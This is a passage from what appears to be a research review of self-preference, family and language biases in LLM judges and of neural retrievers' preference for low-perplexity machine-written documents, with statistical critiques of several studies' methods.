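| Benchmark | Ratio in the lowest-perplexity quarter | Ratio for own outputs the judge recognized | Ratio for own outputs it did not recognize |
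|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |

The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals. On LiveCodeBench, judges still clearly favored their own text among the most predictable outputs, which counts against the claim that perplexity explains all self-preference. On the other two benchmarks, they showed little or no self-preference among such outputs.

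On HealthBench, the plain average of the nine judges' ratios was 0.99 before any matching, so there was hardly any self-preference for matching to remove. The corresponding averages were 1.79 on LiveCodeBench and 1.11 on IFEval, so matching may have reduced the bias on both, though the comparison is rough because the combined ratios may weight the judges differently. HealthBench may also understate self-preference, because models from the judges' own families voted on the correct verdicts. When Pombal and colleagues left a judge's family out of the vote, the ratio for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

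The matching was coarse because a quarter of all outputs can span a wide range of perplexity, and a judge's own texts probably cluster at the lower end of that range. If its own texts in that quarter averaged 0.2 nats per token and other models' texts averaged 0.4, predictability could still cause some of the remaining preference. The quarters also mix different problems, so a judge's code for a hard problem may be grouped with another model's code for an easy one. A closer test would pair two solutions to the same problem with nearly equal perplexity.

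The higher-perplexity quarters provide little evidence, because a judge's own outputs rarely had high perplexity. In the third quarter on LiveCodeBench, for example, the estimated ratio was 17.63, with a confidence interval from 0 to 44.

Recognition made a larger difference than perplexity on LiveCodeBench. Judges were unusually lenient toward their own code when they recognized it and unusually strict when they did not. But a judge might claim code as its own because the code looks correct, and pass it for the same reason. The recognized outputs may also have been more predictable. Some judges may recognize their own code more often than others, so the recognized and unrecognized groups could contain different mixtures of lenient and strict models.

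One could test the recognition account on other models' outputs that a judge misidentifies as its own. If a judge scores text higher because it identifies the text as its own, it should score these outputs higher too.

### Changing the label but not the text

Panickssery and colleagues tested the effect of stated authorship by attaching correct or swapped source labels to the same summaries. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. The labels had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2.

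Chae and colleagues studied labels more thoroughly, using the sets of story elements described earlier. In their first experiment, which had no labels, the raw gap between a model's scores for its own sets and for the others varied widely. On a seven-point scale, Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the rest, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower.

The near-zero average advantage reported earlier depended on excluding two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion to two adjacent scores. With all ten judges included, an advantage of 0.18 points remained after adjusting for set quality and judge strictness. Another analysis of all ten judges, which allowed the effect to vary by judge, found no significant average self-preference but large differences between judges. Some judges could therefore favor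 their own choices and others mark them down even when the average is near zero.

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of sets for each judge. Each pair had one set chosen by the judge and one chosen by another model, and the judge had given both similar scores when they were unlabeled. The judge then rated each set separately, under a prompt that described it either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Each set appeared under both descriptions.

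| Who actually chose the set | Average score when labeled as the judge's own | Average score when labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The average shift was about 0.43 points, but the judges differed in how the labels changed their scores. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges raised scores for sets labeled as their own and lowered them for sets labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under their own label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other label.

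A further test used 90 research proposals that the models had written and Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24 on ten-point scales, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The label may therefore affect scores through the judge's expectations of what its own proposals are like, as well as through a general preference for them.

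Being told who wrote a text is therefore a second possible cause of self-preference, separate from the text's predictability. But because the experiment told judges who the author was, it doesn't show that they work out authorship themselves. It also didn't vary predictability, so it can't rule out that judges favor familiar wording as well as text labeled as their own.

### Disguising the author

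When texts are unlabeled, a judge can identify its own only from their wording or content. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to hide those clues. Their main task was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason, and judges then compared pairs of these answers. Mahbub and Feng kept pairs in which only one answer was correct and discarded verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was swapped. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

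In these cases, recognition and preference had a correlation of 0.63, so a judge was more likely to choose its own wrong answer if it had recognized that answer as its own in a separate prompt. Mahbub and Feng then changed the answers in two ways. In one, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. In the other, the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style.

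They had expected both changes to reduce self-preference. The explanations considered so far make the following predictions about how often a judge should choose its own wrong answer:

| Explanation | Two synonyms in the judge's answer | Judge paraphrases the rival's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The judge favors predictable wording | Less often | Less often |
| The judge recognizes and favors its own style | Less often | Less often |
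| The judge favors the conclusion it agrees with | Little change | Little change, or more often if style had been helping the rival |
| Observed result | Less often | More often |

The synonym result could be explained by judges favoring predictable text or by judges recognizing their own text, because changing two words can noticeably change the perplexity of a short answer. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two words in a 40-token explanation and 0.01 to each of their synonyms, swapping in the synonyms raises the average surprise by about 0.2 nats per token, not counting any effect on later words.

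Mahbub and Feng checked that the synonyms had not made the answers worse. Human raters compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no detectable difference in quality. Judges also reacted less to the same changes when neither answer was their own. Mahbub and Feng attribute this difference in reaction to recognition, but predictability could explain it too. Small edits tend to raise the perplexity of a model's own text more than that of other text, an observation from detection research that inspired the experiment.

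Self-recognition doesn't explain some of their results well. The table below shows four more judges. Accuracy is how often the judge chose the rival's correct answer when its own was wrong, and recognition is how accurately it identified its own text overall.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after synonyms | Recognition before | Recognition after synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
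| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Mistral-Small had the strongest preference for its own wrong answers and improved most after the change, yet it almost never identified its own text correctly. A programming test had a similar result. When another model restyled Llama 3.3 70B's faulty code without changing its output, Llama chose GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct solution over its own 54.5% of the time, up from 22.7%. The rate at which it recognized its own code barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. This is weak evidence, since the percentages suggest a sample of only about 22 pairs, but in both cases rewording changed the model's verdicts without a similar change in how often it said it recognized its own text. The models may have favored predictable text, or they may have responded to style in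 a way that does not show up when a researcher asks about authorship.

The paraphrase result contradicts the simplest forms of both accounts. Paraphrasing the rival's answer in the judge's style should have made it more predictable and harder to tell from the judge's own answer, but recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles match, a judge relies on which answer it agrees with, both to decide which is better and to guess which it wrote.

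The human raters assessed the synonym replacements, not the paraphrases, so the judges may also have weakened the rival's argument while paraphrasing it, especially if they had misunderstood the passage. Mahbub and Feng did not report perplexities, so it is unclear how much more predictable the paraphrases were.

Predictability could also still explain the preference if the verdict depends mainly on the few tokens that state the conclusion. A paraphrase has to keep the rival's conclusion, and the judge found a different one more probable when it answered the question. The judge's own answer could therefore keep its advantage even when the average perplexities match. It is then hard to tell whether the judge favors an answer because it is predictable or because the judge agrees with it, since a model's answer is largely the one to which it gives a high probability.

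The stronger judges evidently gave weight to explanations in their own words as well as to agreement. In another experiment, Mahbub and Feng paired the rival's correct option with an explanation that the judge had written, and the judge's wrong option with an explanation from the rival. Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 became more likely to choose the correct option, even though it contradicted their original answers. The two smaller judges became less likely to choose it. A judge's own explanation is easier for it to recognize and is also likely to be more predictable. Comparing it with an equally predictable explanation from another model would help to show which property mattered.

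## How much perplexity explains of family and language preferences

A judge's own output usually has lower perplexity for that judge than other text does, so comparing only texts with similar perplexity leaves few to compare. Researchers can instead keep all the comparisons and adjust for perplexity statistically. They have done this for two biases: family preference, where a judge favors text from models in its own family, such as Llama or Qwen, and a preference for answers in English over answers in other languages. English and text from the judge's own family are both usually easier for the judge to predict, so either bias could be a by-product of a preference for predictable text.

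### Adjusting a bias for perplexity

A researcher first measures the bias as the gap in support between the favored texts and the rest, then fits a regression, a formula that predicts the judge's verdict from several features at once. If the features include both perplexity and the texts' group (their family or language), the group's coefficient estimates the gap between equally predictable texts. Perplexity accounts for the difference between the original gap and this adjusted one.

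In a linear regression, the absorbed part is a product:

absorbed gap = (extra support per nat of predictability) × (difference in predictability between the groups)

Suppose a judge supports its own family's answers 10 percentage points more than other answers. Its family's answers are also more predictable by 1 nat per token, and within each group, each additional nat per token is associated with 6 more points of support. Perplexity then accounts for 6 of the 10 points and leaves 4 unexplained. If the two groups were equally predictable, perplexity would account for none of the gap, however much the judge favored predictable text. An error in measuring either the difference in predictability or the support associated with each nat changes the result.

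### Separating family preference from quality

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, in *Who Judges Matters*, applied this method to four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts from three chatbot benchmarks. One judge from each family then compared all six pairings of the families' answers in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers, so the study concerns family preference rather than self-preference. An answer's support was 1 if it won in both orders, 0.5 if it won in one and 0 if it lost in both.

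The obvious measure of family preference, how much more a judge supports its own family than the other families, does not separate bias from answer quality. The Qwen judge looked heavily biased at 0.160 and the Yi judge looked impartial at −0.004, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's were the weakest.

This measure cannot separate bias from quality. The two answers in a comparison share one point, so a judge's average support for the four families always adds up to 2. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620, which left 1.380 for the other three families, an average of 0.460 each. Its score is the difference, 0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160. Any judge that gave Qwen 0.620 would get the same score, whether it was biased or Qwen's answers deserved that much support.

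Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620, while the other three judges gave them an average of 0.544. The Qwen judge's extra support was therefore 0.076, less than half the original figure.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Uncorrected preference | Corrected preference |
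|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Small mismatches come from rounding. The Yi judge favors its own family as much as the Qwen judge does, but Yi's weak answers had hidden this preference.

The correction also has a simple algebraic form. Let b(c) be the general strength of family c, and let g(j, c) be the extra support that judge j gives it. Both average to zero, so that

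support from judge j for family c = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

For family f and its own judge, the uncorrected measure then equals 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)], and the corrected one equals 4/3 × g(f, f). Strength raised Qwen's uncorrected score by 0.084 and lowered Yi's by 0.080. Across the four families, estimated strength had a correlation of 0.95 with the uncorrected scores and −0.24 with the corrected ones.

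The average corrected preference was 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084). It is this high partly because the other judges favor their own families, which lowers their support for the family in question. The average support that judges gave their own family may be easier to interpret. It was 0.551, compared with the 0.5 expected from an unbiased panel.

The judges' strong position bias probably hides some of the preference. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% of pairs with the Gemma judge. Random error alone cannot explain rates above 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time gives contradictory verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Pairs with contradictory verdicts count as 0.5 for each side, so they add nothing to the measured preference. The preference was 0.211 among pairs with consistent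 verdicts, but these are a selected group, with far more verdicts from the Qwen judge than from the Gemma judge.

Family preference can change which answer wins. When one judge on a panel came from the same model family as one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel with one judge from each family. Ordinary disagreement between judges accounts for some of this, since removing one family from the balanced panel also changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

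### Family preference in other judges

Several other studies have found family preference, but not in every family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings of 5,364 answers to control for quality. It found that GPT and Claude judges gave extra credit to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal and colleagues) found family preference even where a program could check the answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient toward their own families when judging. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant preference for any of three families after subtracting human ratings and the opinions shared by judges from other families.

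*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a similar fixed-answer comparison. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers. The whole panel ranked Claude Opus 5's answers best on average, so the fact that it ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals' doesn't by itself show extreme favoritism. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of its rivals', yet it placed them 0.32 positions higher on average than the other judges did.

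Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. This average includes the judges' own answers, which they ranked 1.22 positions higher than all the other judges did. If both averages cover the same rankings, they imply that a judge ranks its own answer about 1.4 positions higher than judges from other families do, and an answer from a sibling model in its family about 1.2 positions higher. Most of a judge's preference for its own answer would then also apply to its sibling's. A preference for predictable text would produce this pattern if sibling models write alike, but Ansari and colleagues did not measure perplexity.

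### Adding predictability to the regression

Awuni and colleagues measured perplexity using each judge's own probabilities. Answers from models in the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for answers from other families, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

Their logistic regression predicted the log-odds of support, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of support. It controlled for each family's strength, similarity of style, length, and the identity of the judge and candidate families. The coefficient for belonging to the judge's family was 0.299, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 57%. When they added the difference in log-probability between the two answers, the coefficient fell 61%, to 0.116, which would raise a 50% chance to 53%. The remaining family preference was statistically significant.

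Predictability had a modest association with support. When an answer's log-probability advantage over its rival was one standard deviation larger, its log-odds of winning rose by 0.144, enough to turn an even contest into a 54% chance. For predictability to lower the family coefficient by 0.183, same-family answers must have led by about 1.3 standard deviations, according to the product formula, which is only approximate for logistic regression. Predictability therefore absorbed much of the family coefficient mainly because families differed so much in how predictable their answers were to each judge, rather than because judges responded strongly to predictability.

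The association was almost as strong for answers from other families as for answers from the judge's own family. This fits the Chatbot Arena results, in which judges preferred the more predictable answer whether or not they had generated it.

### Why 61% is not a causal share

The 61% figure describes a change in a coefficient. As Awuni and colleagues warn, it does not show that predictability causes 61% of family preference.

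A logistic coefficient can change when a researcher adds a variable unrelated to the bias. Suppose that belonging to the judge's family always adds 1 to an answer's log-odds of support. Half the answers in each group are weak and start at −2, and half are strong and start at 2. Average support is then 50% for other families' answers and 61% for the judge's own family. A regression that ignores quality gives a family coefficient of 0.45, while one that includes quality gives 1, even though the two groups are equally good. Adding such variables usually makes coefficients larger, so this effect is unlikely to explain the drop from 0.299 to 0.116 and may have hidden a small part of it.

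Shared style is a more serious alternative explanation, as it is for self-preference. A Qwen judge may approve of another Qwen model's habits for reasons other than their predictability. Controlling for log-probability would still shrink the family coefficient considerably, because log-probability measures resemblance to the judge's own writing more finely than a yes-or-no family label does. The control for style would not prevent this, because it used a general measure of text similarity, which can miss details such as lists and hedging.

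Answer quality could also inflate the 61%. The regression adjusted for each family's overall strength, but not for the quality of each answer. If better answers tend to be more predictable, some of the 0.144 coefficient reflects good judgment. Good judgment can't explain family preference, because all four judges saw the same answers, yet the regression uses the whole coefficient to account for it. If half of the 0.144 came from quality, the share of family preference explained by perplexity would be closer to 30%.

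The correction that worked for family preference could help here too. If an answer is more predictable to the Qwen judge than to the other three judges, one could test whether the Qwen judge also supports it more than they do. The answer's quality is the same for every judge, so quality alone could not produce this pattern.

Awuni and colleagues checked their results against human labels. Two researchers with training in language processing compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them, and agreed on 266. Of these, 248 had verdicts from all four judges. On this subset, adding the human verdict to the regression changed the family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382, so quality did not seem to explain family preference. But the design made this outcome very likely, because every judge saw every pair, so the quality of an answer was the same whether or not the judge came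 from the family that wrote it. The human labels would have been more informative about the predictability coefficient, which differences in quality could explain, but the reported check covers only the family coefficient.

The regression is also limited because its log-probabilities cover only the first 400 characters of each answer, or roughly 70 words. If the predictability of the rest also affects the verdict, the regression misses that effect and leaves too much family preference unexplained. But a family's stock phrases may be concentrated in its opening sentences, in which case the excerpt would exaggerate how much more predictable the whole answer is. Awuni and colleagues did not report how the 61% changes with a longer excerpt.

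### English answers against translated ones

Zhou, Luo and colleagues, in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked whether perplexity explains judges' preferences between languages. They used MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that professional translators translated from English into 14 languages. Each of seven judges saw a question with a correct and an incorrect answer, one of them in English and the other in another language. The prompt told the judge to ignore the answers' language.

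They measured the preference for English as a difference in accuracy:

English preference = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

If a judge is right 90% of the time when the English answer is correct and 70% of the time when the other answer is correct, its preference for English is 20 percentage points. A judge unaffected by language would score about 0, even if it made many mistakes.

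Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, Aya-Expanse-32B, a multilingual model, still favored English almost every time, but M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained specifically for multilingual judging, almost always favored the language of the question. A preference for predictable text could explain M-Prometheus-14B's switch away from English, since an answer in the same language as the question is usually more predictable to a model. But people also expect the languages to match, so the judge may simply have treated a matching language as part of a good answer.

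A short answer from a dataset can have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently. Zhou, Luo and colleagues therefore asked each judge the question without the options, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the dataset's answers in the style of the judge's response. They calculated perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. They also removed questions that make no sense without the options, such as those beginning "Which of the following".

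The correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 given earlier for M-Prometheus means that differences in log-perplexity explained roughly 9% to 16% (the correlation squared) of the variation in its preferences. Perplexity didn't fully explain the language preference either, since at the same difference in log-perplexity, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

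To measure what language adds, Zhou, Luo and colleagues fitted two regressions, where Δ is the difference in log-perplexity between the answers:

Perplexity only: preference = a + b × Δ

Perplexity and language: preference = a + b × Δ + c(language)

The constants a and b can differ between the two regressions, and c(language) is a separate adjustment for each language paired with English. Language's additional contribution is the increase in explained variance from the perplexity-only regression to the fuller one. It was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese. This comparison favors perplexity because it attributes to perplexity any variation that perplexity and language could both explain.

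An F-test indicated that language improved the prediction, but when there are many comparisons, even a tiny improvement can be statistically significant. With 100,000 independent comparisons, for example, 14 language adjustments that raised explained variance from 15% to 15.1% would be highly significant.

Explained variance also measures something different from the 61% for family preference. Judges' preferences vary widely from question to question for reasons unrelated to language, such as whether the judge knows the answer. Perplexity could therefore explain little of the total variation and still account for most of the average preference for English. Comparing this directly with the family result would require the language coefficients before and after adding perplexity.

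### Perplexity is hard to compare across languages

Average surprise per token can make an unfamiliar language look predictable. Tokenizers often split words from such a language into many small pieces, and the later pieces of a word may be easy to predict from the earlier ones. Suppose an English sentence has 20 tokens with an average surprise of 2 nats each, and its translation has 50 tokens with an average of 1.6. The translation has lower perplexity (5.0 against 7.4), even though its total surprise is twice as high (80 nats against 40).

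*Apples to Apples?* (2026) gives an example from BLOOM, a multilingual model whose training data included very little Russian. Among Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian versions of the same text, the Russian had the lowest perplexity. But the ranking by total surprise matched the amount of training data in each language.

Dividing total surprise by bytes instead of tokens does not solve the problem, because some scripts need more bytes for the same content. Khmer typically uses three bytes per character, while English uses one. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) adds that surprise per byte depends on the tokenizer, though many researchers assume it does not. According to *Apples to Apples?*, the fairest measure is total surprise over texts with the same meaning.

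Zhou, Luo and colleagues had parallel translations but used the average surprise per token rather than the total. Their perplexity measure may therefore have understated how surprising answers in Yoruba were to the judge. The regression would then attribute to language some of what total surprise could have explained. They found one of the largest contributions from language in Yoruba, so part of that result may come from the tokenizer. Any errors in GPT-4.1's rewriting, which they could not check by hand, would also make perplexity seem less important than it is.

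### When surprising languages get higher scores

The language effect persists even with a better measure of surprise. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used total surprise on the same content in 23 languages. Its evaluators scored one response at a time. Four were chat models that gave ratings from 1 to 5, and four were reward models, which are trained to output a score directly. For one reward model's underlying language model, total surprise was 2.6 times as high for Hebrew as for English, while surprise per token was nearly the same.

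Languages with less training data received higher scores. Among the chat models, average ratings for the same content differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, with Hindi near the top and Italian and French near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher average scores to languages with higher average surprise (rank correlation 0.81). Language still helped predict every reward model's scores after adjusting for surprise. Within a single language, however, more surprising responses in the chat categories mostly received lower scores. Total surprise rises with length, so a bias against long responses could contribute to this.

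Poor comprehension could explain both these results and the preference for English answers, although the two seem to contradict each other. Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored the worse response from each pair in the benchmark. An evaluator that misses faults in Hebrew would give such a response too high a score. The same evaluator may still prefer a clear English answer to a Hebrew one it understands poorly. Scoring good responses as well would test this, because poor comprehension should not raise their scores.

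Comparing two texts in the same language avoids most of the tokenizer problem. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired human-written text with versions that had passed through machine translation, using 200 examples in each of 30 languages. GPT-4o's preference for the machine-translated version was weakest in languages with plenty of training data and strongest in those with little.

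Judges favored the machine version more often when it was more predictable given an English translation. They also favored it more often when the activations it produced in a model were closer to those of English text. Both findings are correlations, and the two properties may overlap. But closeness to English could be one of the things perplexity does not measure, which would help explain a preference for English-like text even when two texts are equally predictable.

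### Why the family and language results differ

Perplexity appears to explain much of family preference but less of the preference for English. Part of this difference probably comes from how perplexity was measured. In the family study, each judge compared two answers to the same prompt using one tokenizer, mostly or entirely on English text, so the gap of 0.69 nats per token is fairly easy to interpret. In the language study, the tokenizer could shrink or even reverse the gap, which would reduce the share of the bias that perplexity explains.

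Family bias and language bias also differ. A judge that sees only the answers can respond to family only through their text, and log-probability reflects many of the ways a text can resemble the judge's own writing. An answer's language affects how familiar the text is, but also whether the judge can understand it and whether it suits someone who asked in that language. If poor comprehension is a large part of language bias, getting a judge to give familiar text less weight would do little to correct it.

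## Search models that rank low-perplexity documents higher

The studies of family and language preference adjusted for perplexity without changing any text. Studies of search models come closer to an experiment because they compare different wordings of the same document. Traditional search engines score a document mainly by the words it shares with the query. Neural search models, or retrievers, convert the query and each document into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their content) and calculate a relevance score from these vectors. Most began as language models such as BERT, which learned to predict hidden words in a text, and were then trained to match queries with documents.

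### Human and machine versions in one collection

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts from the SciFact dataset and 109,739 Wikipedia documents from NQ320K. They asked only for a rewrite and left the search query out of the prompt, so Llama 2 could not tailor its version to the query. They then searched collections that contained both versions of every document. The table shows how often a relevant original and a relevant rewrite ranked first for SciFact's 300 queries.

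| Search model | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE (retriever) | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B (retriever) | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever (retriever) | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| monoT5 (re-ranker) | 19.7% | 39.7% |

A re-ranker such as monoT5 processes the query and document together and reorders the results of a first search. All the neural models favored the machine versions, while BM25 favored the human ones. Dai and colleagues call the neural models' preference source bias. They measure it as the human figure minus the machine figure, divided by the average of the two. A negative number means that the model favors machine text. For ANCE, the result is (15.3 − 24.7) / 20.0, or −47%.

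The machine versions do not seem to have been more relevant. Raters who did not know which version was which compared 50 pairs each from SciFact and NQ320K, and found the two versions equally relevant in 99 of the 100 pairs. They also rated the versions equal in quality in 86% of the SciFact pairs and 90% of the NQ320K pairs, although all three raters agreed on only about half of those quality verdicts. The raters were the researchers and their colleagues.

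The machine-written versions had lower perplexity under BERT. BERT predicts a word from the text on both sides of it, so Dai and colleagues hid each token in turn and averaged the negative log-probabilities BERT assigned to the hidden tokens, which gives a form of log-perplexity. They suggested that machine-written text is easier for retrievers built on such models to represent.

### Using authorship to estimate the effect of perplexity

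Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, tried to establish whether low perplexity causes the higher scores. Their causal diagram has three paths:

- source (human or machine) → perplexity → relevance score
- meaning of the document → perplexity
- meaning of the document and query → true relevance → relevance score

A document's meaning is a confounder because it affects both perplexity and relevance. For example, a casual conversation is easier to predict than a research paper and answers different queries. A correlation between perplexity and relevance scores would therefore reflect these differences in content as well as any effect of predictability.

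To remove the influence of meaning, Wang and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a method common in economics. An instrument is something that changes the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument was the document's source, coded 1 for machine and 0 for human. The estimate has two stages:

1. Predict each document's perplexity from its source alone.
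2. Estimate how the relevance score changes with that predicted perplexity.

When the instrument has only two values, the result is a simple ratio:

effect of perplexity = (average machine score − average human score) / (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)

On DL19, a set of web search queries, the machine versions had a perplexity 0.44 lower on Wang and colleagues' scale. Each one-unit increase in perplexity lowered ANCE's score by an estimated 0.44 points, which implies that ANCE scored the machine versions about 0.19 points higher (0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 0.19).

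The main analysis tested six retrievers on three datasets, using only documents relevant to the query: DL19, TREC-COVID (biomedical research) and SCIDOCS (scientific papers). Of the 18 estimates, 16 were negative, including all ten significant ones. Five of those ten came from DL19 and only one from SCIDOCS. On DL19 alone, the estimates ranged from −28.15 for the RoBERTa retriever to −0.02 for Contriever, but each retriever has its own scale of scores, so this does not show that RoBERTa was more sensitive to perplexity.

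The estimates also don't always match the rankings. On TREC-COVID, RoBERTa strongly favored machine versions in its top three results, with a source bias of −48%, yet its estimated effect was positive (2.42, not significant). The ratio used for the estimate takes the average score over all relevant documents, which can show a different bias from the top few results.

### Other changes that come with a rewrite

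The instrument is valid only if rewriting affects relevance scores through perplexity alone, which is unlikely. Dai and colleagues found that the two versions of a typical document shared only about 60% of their combined vocabulary on SciFact and 40% on NQ320K. The machine versions were also shorter, by 13% on NQ320K, and seemed to concentrate on fewer topics. Any of these differences could affect how well a document's vector matches a query.

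The two-stage estimate cannot distinguish these routes because it attributes the whole difference in scores to perplexity. If the DL19 rewrites were also three words shorter on average, dividing the same 0.19 points by three would give an "effect" of about 0.06 points for each word removed, and it would look about as significant. The method expresses source bias in units of perplexity without testing whether perplexity caused it.

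Length appears to be another reason retrievers favor machine text. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested five retrievers trained on relevance labels, using 14 datasets. The retrievers favored the machine versions in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset. When the machine versions were replaced with ones longer than the human versions, the retrievers still favored machine text in 64 of the 70 combinations, but often by much less. A different model wrote the longer versions, so length was not the only change.

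Wang and colleagues also varied perplexity among machine-written documents, which avoids comparing human with machine text. They had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at different sampling temperatures. ANCE's average relevance score fell as average perplexity rose, with correlations below −0.8 on all three datasets. For each temperature and dataset, raters checked 20 rewrites and nearly always found them as relevant as the originals.

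This is better evidence, but the effect may be very small, since a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep it is. On SCIDOCS, the perplexity gap between human and machine versions was 0.41 at temperature 0 and 0.38 at temperature 0.6, and the estimated effects for the BERT retriever were −2.29 and −2.46. Multiplying each effect by its gap recovers the difference in scores, which was about 0.94 at temperature 0 and 0.93 at temperature 0.6. If perplexity had an effect of −2.29 per unit, the difference at temperature 0.6 should have been 0.87. The retriever's scores therefore barely changed when perplexity changed within machine text, although Wang and colleagues treat the similar estimates as a sign of robustness.

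### An argument from the training objectives

Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a retriever might favor predictable text. It compares two losses, which are quantities that training tries to reduce. The language-modeling loss L1 is the document's log-perplexity. The retrieval loss L2 is the negative of the relevance score, so a lower L2 means a higher score. For a retriever that averages the vectors of a document's tokens, they derive

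gradient of L2 = K × gradient of L1

where the multiplication is entry by entry and every entry of K is positive. A gradient describes how a loss responds to a small change, here a change in the document's token vectors. The equation therefore means that nudging any entry of those vectors in the direction that makes the text more predictable also raises its relevance score. If a rewrite makes every token more predictable and counts as a small change, the rewrite should get a higher score than the original.

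The proof needs three conditions. The averaged vectors of a query and a relevant document must point in the same direction. The matrix that turns vectors back into words must be semi-orthogonal, meaning its rows have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. After retrieval training, the step from text to vectors must be the exact inverse of the step from vectors to text. Taken literally, the third condition would let the model recover every token with certainty. Every document would then have a perplexity of 1, so a retriever could not favor documents with lower perplexity. Also, a rewrite that replaces much of the vocabulary is not a small change.

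In support of the theory, Wang and colleagues report that retrievers that were better at predicting hidden words also tended to rank documents more accurately, except for Contriever. But a generally stronger model could be better at both tasks even if perplexity and relevance scores were not linked. The derivation is best understood as showing how the two objectives could overlap in a simplified model.

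### Correcting the scores at ranking time

The proposed remedy, Causal Diagnosis and Correction, leaves the retriever unchanged and adjusts its scores:

corrected score = original score − estimated effect × perplexity

Because the estimated effect is usually negative, less predictable documents gain points. In the ANCE example, a human document with a perplexity 0.44 higher than its machine version gains 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.19 points, relative to that version, enough to cancel the average gap.

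Wang and colleagues estimated the effect from 128 training examples for DL19 and applied the correction to the top ten results on all three datasets. The table shows their results averaged over the six retrievers. Accuracy is NDCG@3, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first three results.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Source bias before | Source bias after |
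|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL19 | 73.5 | 73.6 | −28.5% | +6.6% |
| TREC-COVID | 61.5 | 59.5 | −54.1% | −24.2% |
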